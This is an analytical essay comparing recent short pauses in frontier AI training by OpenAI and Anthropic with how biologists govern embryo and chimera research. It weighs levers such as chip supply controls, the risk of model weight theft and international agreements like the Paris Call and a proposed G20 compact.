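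This resembles good practice in chimera research, where a team that finds human cells in the wrong place has to deal with them before going on. OpenAI named what had gone wrong and what it would check before restarting, but it alone decided when the checks were good enough. Online commenters quoted by 刘 said after the August pause that a company could also blame safety for a training run that was simply going badly. Outsiders can hardly tell whether safety was the real reason for a pause.

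Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to bad publicity, because it followed no incident. It also went further than the company had led investors to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read its filing as saying that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

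The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group assumes that Anthropic stops only the pretraining run and continues the rest of its research and development. Lifland thinks the true postponement is slightly longer.

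The 42-day delay probably achieves so little because researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods. A run that starts in January would then produce a better model than one that started in November, which would make up for most of the lost time. The estimate would be too low if Anthropic also slowed its other research, and Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

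In the group's model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new AI model to improve future ones has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model. If Anthropic kept this up while AI gradually took over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by four weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up only a few days of progress towards the most important abilities, so the delay is weak evidence that it would make a large sacrifice. The delay may have cost more commercially, since customers will have to wait longer for the next model. The benefit could also be much greater than two or three days suggests, because Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights from theft and gets six weeks to work on that before the new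 model exists.

All three pauses were short, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart. They show that a frontier developer can survive halting part of its work for a few weeks, but not what it would do if its safeguards were still inadequate after six months and a rival was about to overtake it.

### The biologists' levers

Embryologists and chimera researchers had five main reasons to obey the limits on their work: criminal law, public funding, journals, colleagues and the supply of materials. Most of these reasons are weaker for AI developers.

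A British scientist can go to prison for growing an embryo too long, but no AI developer risks prison for training too capable a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would change that, but it has little chance of passing.

Refusing a grant would have almost no effect on a company with more than $100 billion in the bank. The 2015 halt in American public funding for chimera research did not stop privately funded work, and most frontier AI is privately funded. Investors have taken the place of the public funder, and they mostly want faster growth, though they may not be able to insist on it. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This control helps founders slow down or speed up even when shareholders object.

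Governments could still use their buying power by refusing to buy AI from any developer that broke an agreed limit. NIH's genetic engineering rules work in a similar way, covering all such work at any institution that accepts its grants. A refusal to buy would matter only to companies that got a large part of their income from government contracts.

Journals have no close counterpart in AI, because a company can earn billions from a model without publishing how it works. Large customers and cloud platforms could refuse to buy or resell a model that broke the rules. But a company can still use its most dangerous model for its own research without offering it to customers.

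The opinion of colleagues may matter more in AI than it did in biology, because AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says the other companies become much more interested in that practice after a few people do this. At OpenAI, resignations and warnings from former researchers came before Altman talked about a joint pause. But some of the best researchers want to work on the world's most capable model, and a company that stops development for long may lose them. Pressure from colleagues also works only for limits that the profession already believes in, as with the human-monkey embryos.

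### Chips are scarce and weights are easy to copy

The most promising counterpart is the supply of materials. Frontier developers depend on specialised chips, which very few companies can make, just as British embryologists depend on clinics for embryos. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, and only the Dutch company ASML can build the machines that print their finest circuits. The chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide.

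A government could therefore attach conditions to chips as Britain does to embryos. It could require manufacturers to sell only to data centres that accept inspection, or limit how much computing power each company may use for AI research. Lifland favours such a limit over rules that block a model when it reaches a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. The limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of how dangerous a model is, but inspectors would have to tell research apart from serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

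This would be harder with chips than with embryos. An experiment uses up an embryo, so a researcher who loses a licence soon runs out. Chips last for years, and a company that already has a hundred thousand can go on training after its supply is cut off. Better methods also let a developer do more with the chips it has. The control would work best if governments set it up before companies had bought most of the chips they needed, and Anthropic's spending commitments alone suggest time is short.

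Most existing efforts to control chips are meant instead to keep China from catching up. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, and Mowshowitz supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. If such controls work, they lengthen the American lead and make it less risky for American companies to slow down, but they don't oblige any of those companies to do so.

Model weights are the weakest point in any system of control, because they are easy to copy. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than its developer used to train it. An embryo can't be copied, and although stem cells can multiply in a dish, someone who stole them would still have to produce the chimera.

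The timing of a pause therefore matters. A company that stops before training, as Anthropic did, has nothing new for anyone to steal. If a company instead trains a dangerous model and promises not to use it, the model could still be stolen, and RAND did not think any company could yet keep out the most capable states. A pause also does nothing about published models, the best of which come from China and are only some months behind the frontier, so abilities that American companies hold back may soon be available to anyone.

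### What governments have agreed

If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, it can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. If that lead is 6 to 12 months, a six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but puts more weight on export controls and on what democratic countries can do by themselves.

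The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was one of several international efforts that began in late 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to the technology news site The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A company could therefore sign the Paris Call and then train a much more dangerous model without breaking its commitments.

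Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. It would reach further than the Paris Call because the G20 includes the United States and China, but so far it is only a proposal. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so British companies may have neither for some time.

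The United States and China have taken one small step together with a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which the White House announced in September. Amodei applauds the hotline in a footnote to his November essay. The White House has also published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says advocates industry-wide measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

None of these agreements requires a company or a country to stop training at any point. The hotline may still be useful if the two governments are in something like an assurance game, because each would learn a little more about what the other is doing. But each side chooses what to report, and neither can use the hotline to check whether the other has paused.

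Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume their research, as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would therefore give up part of its lead, which is at most a year, to find out whether China would stop too.
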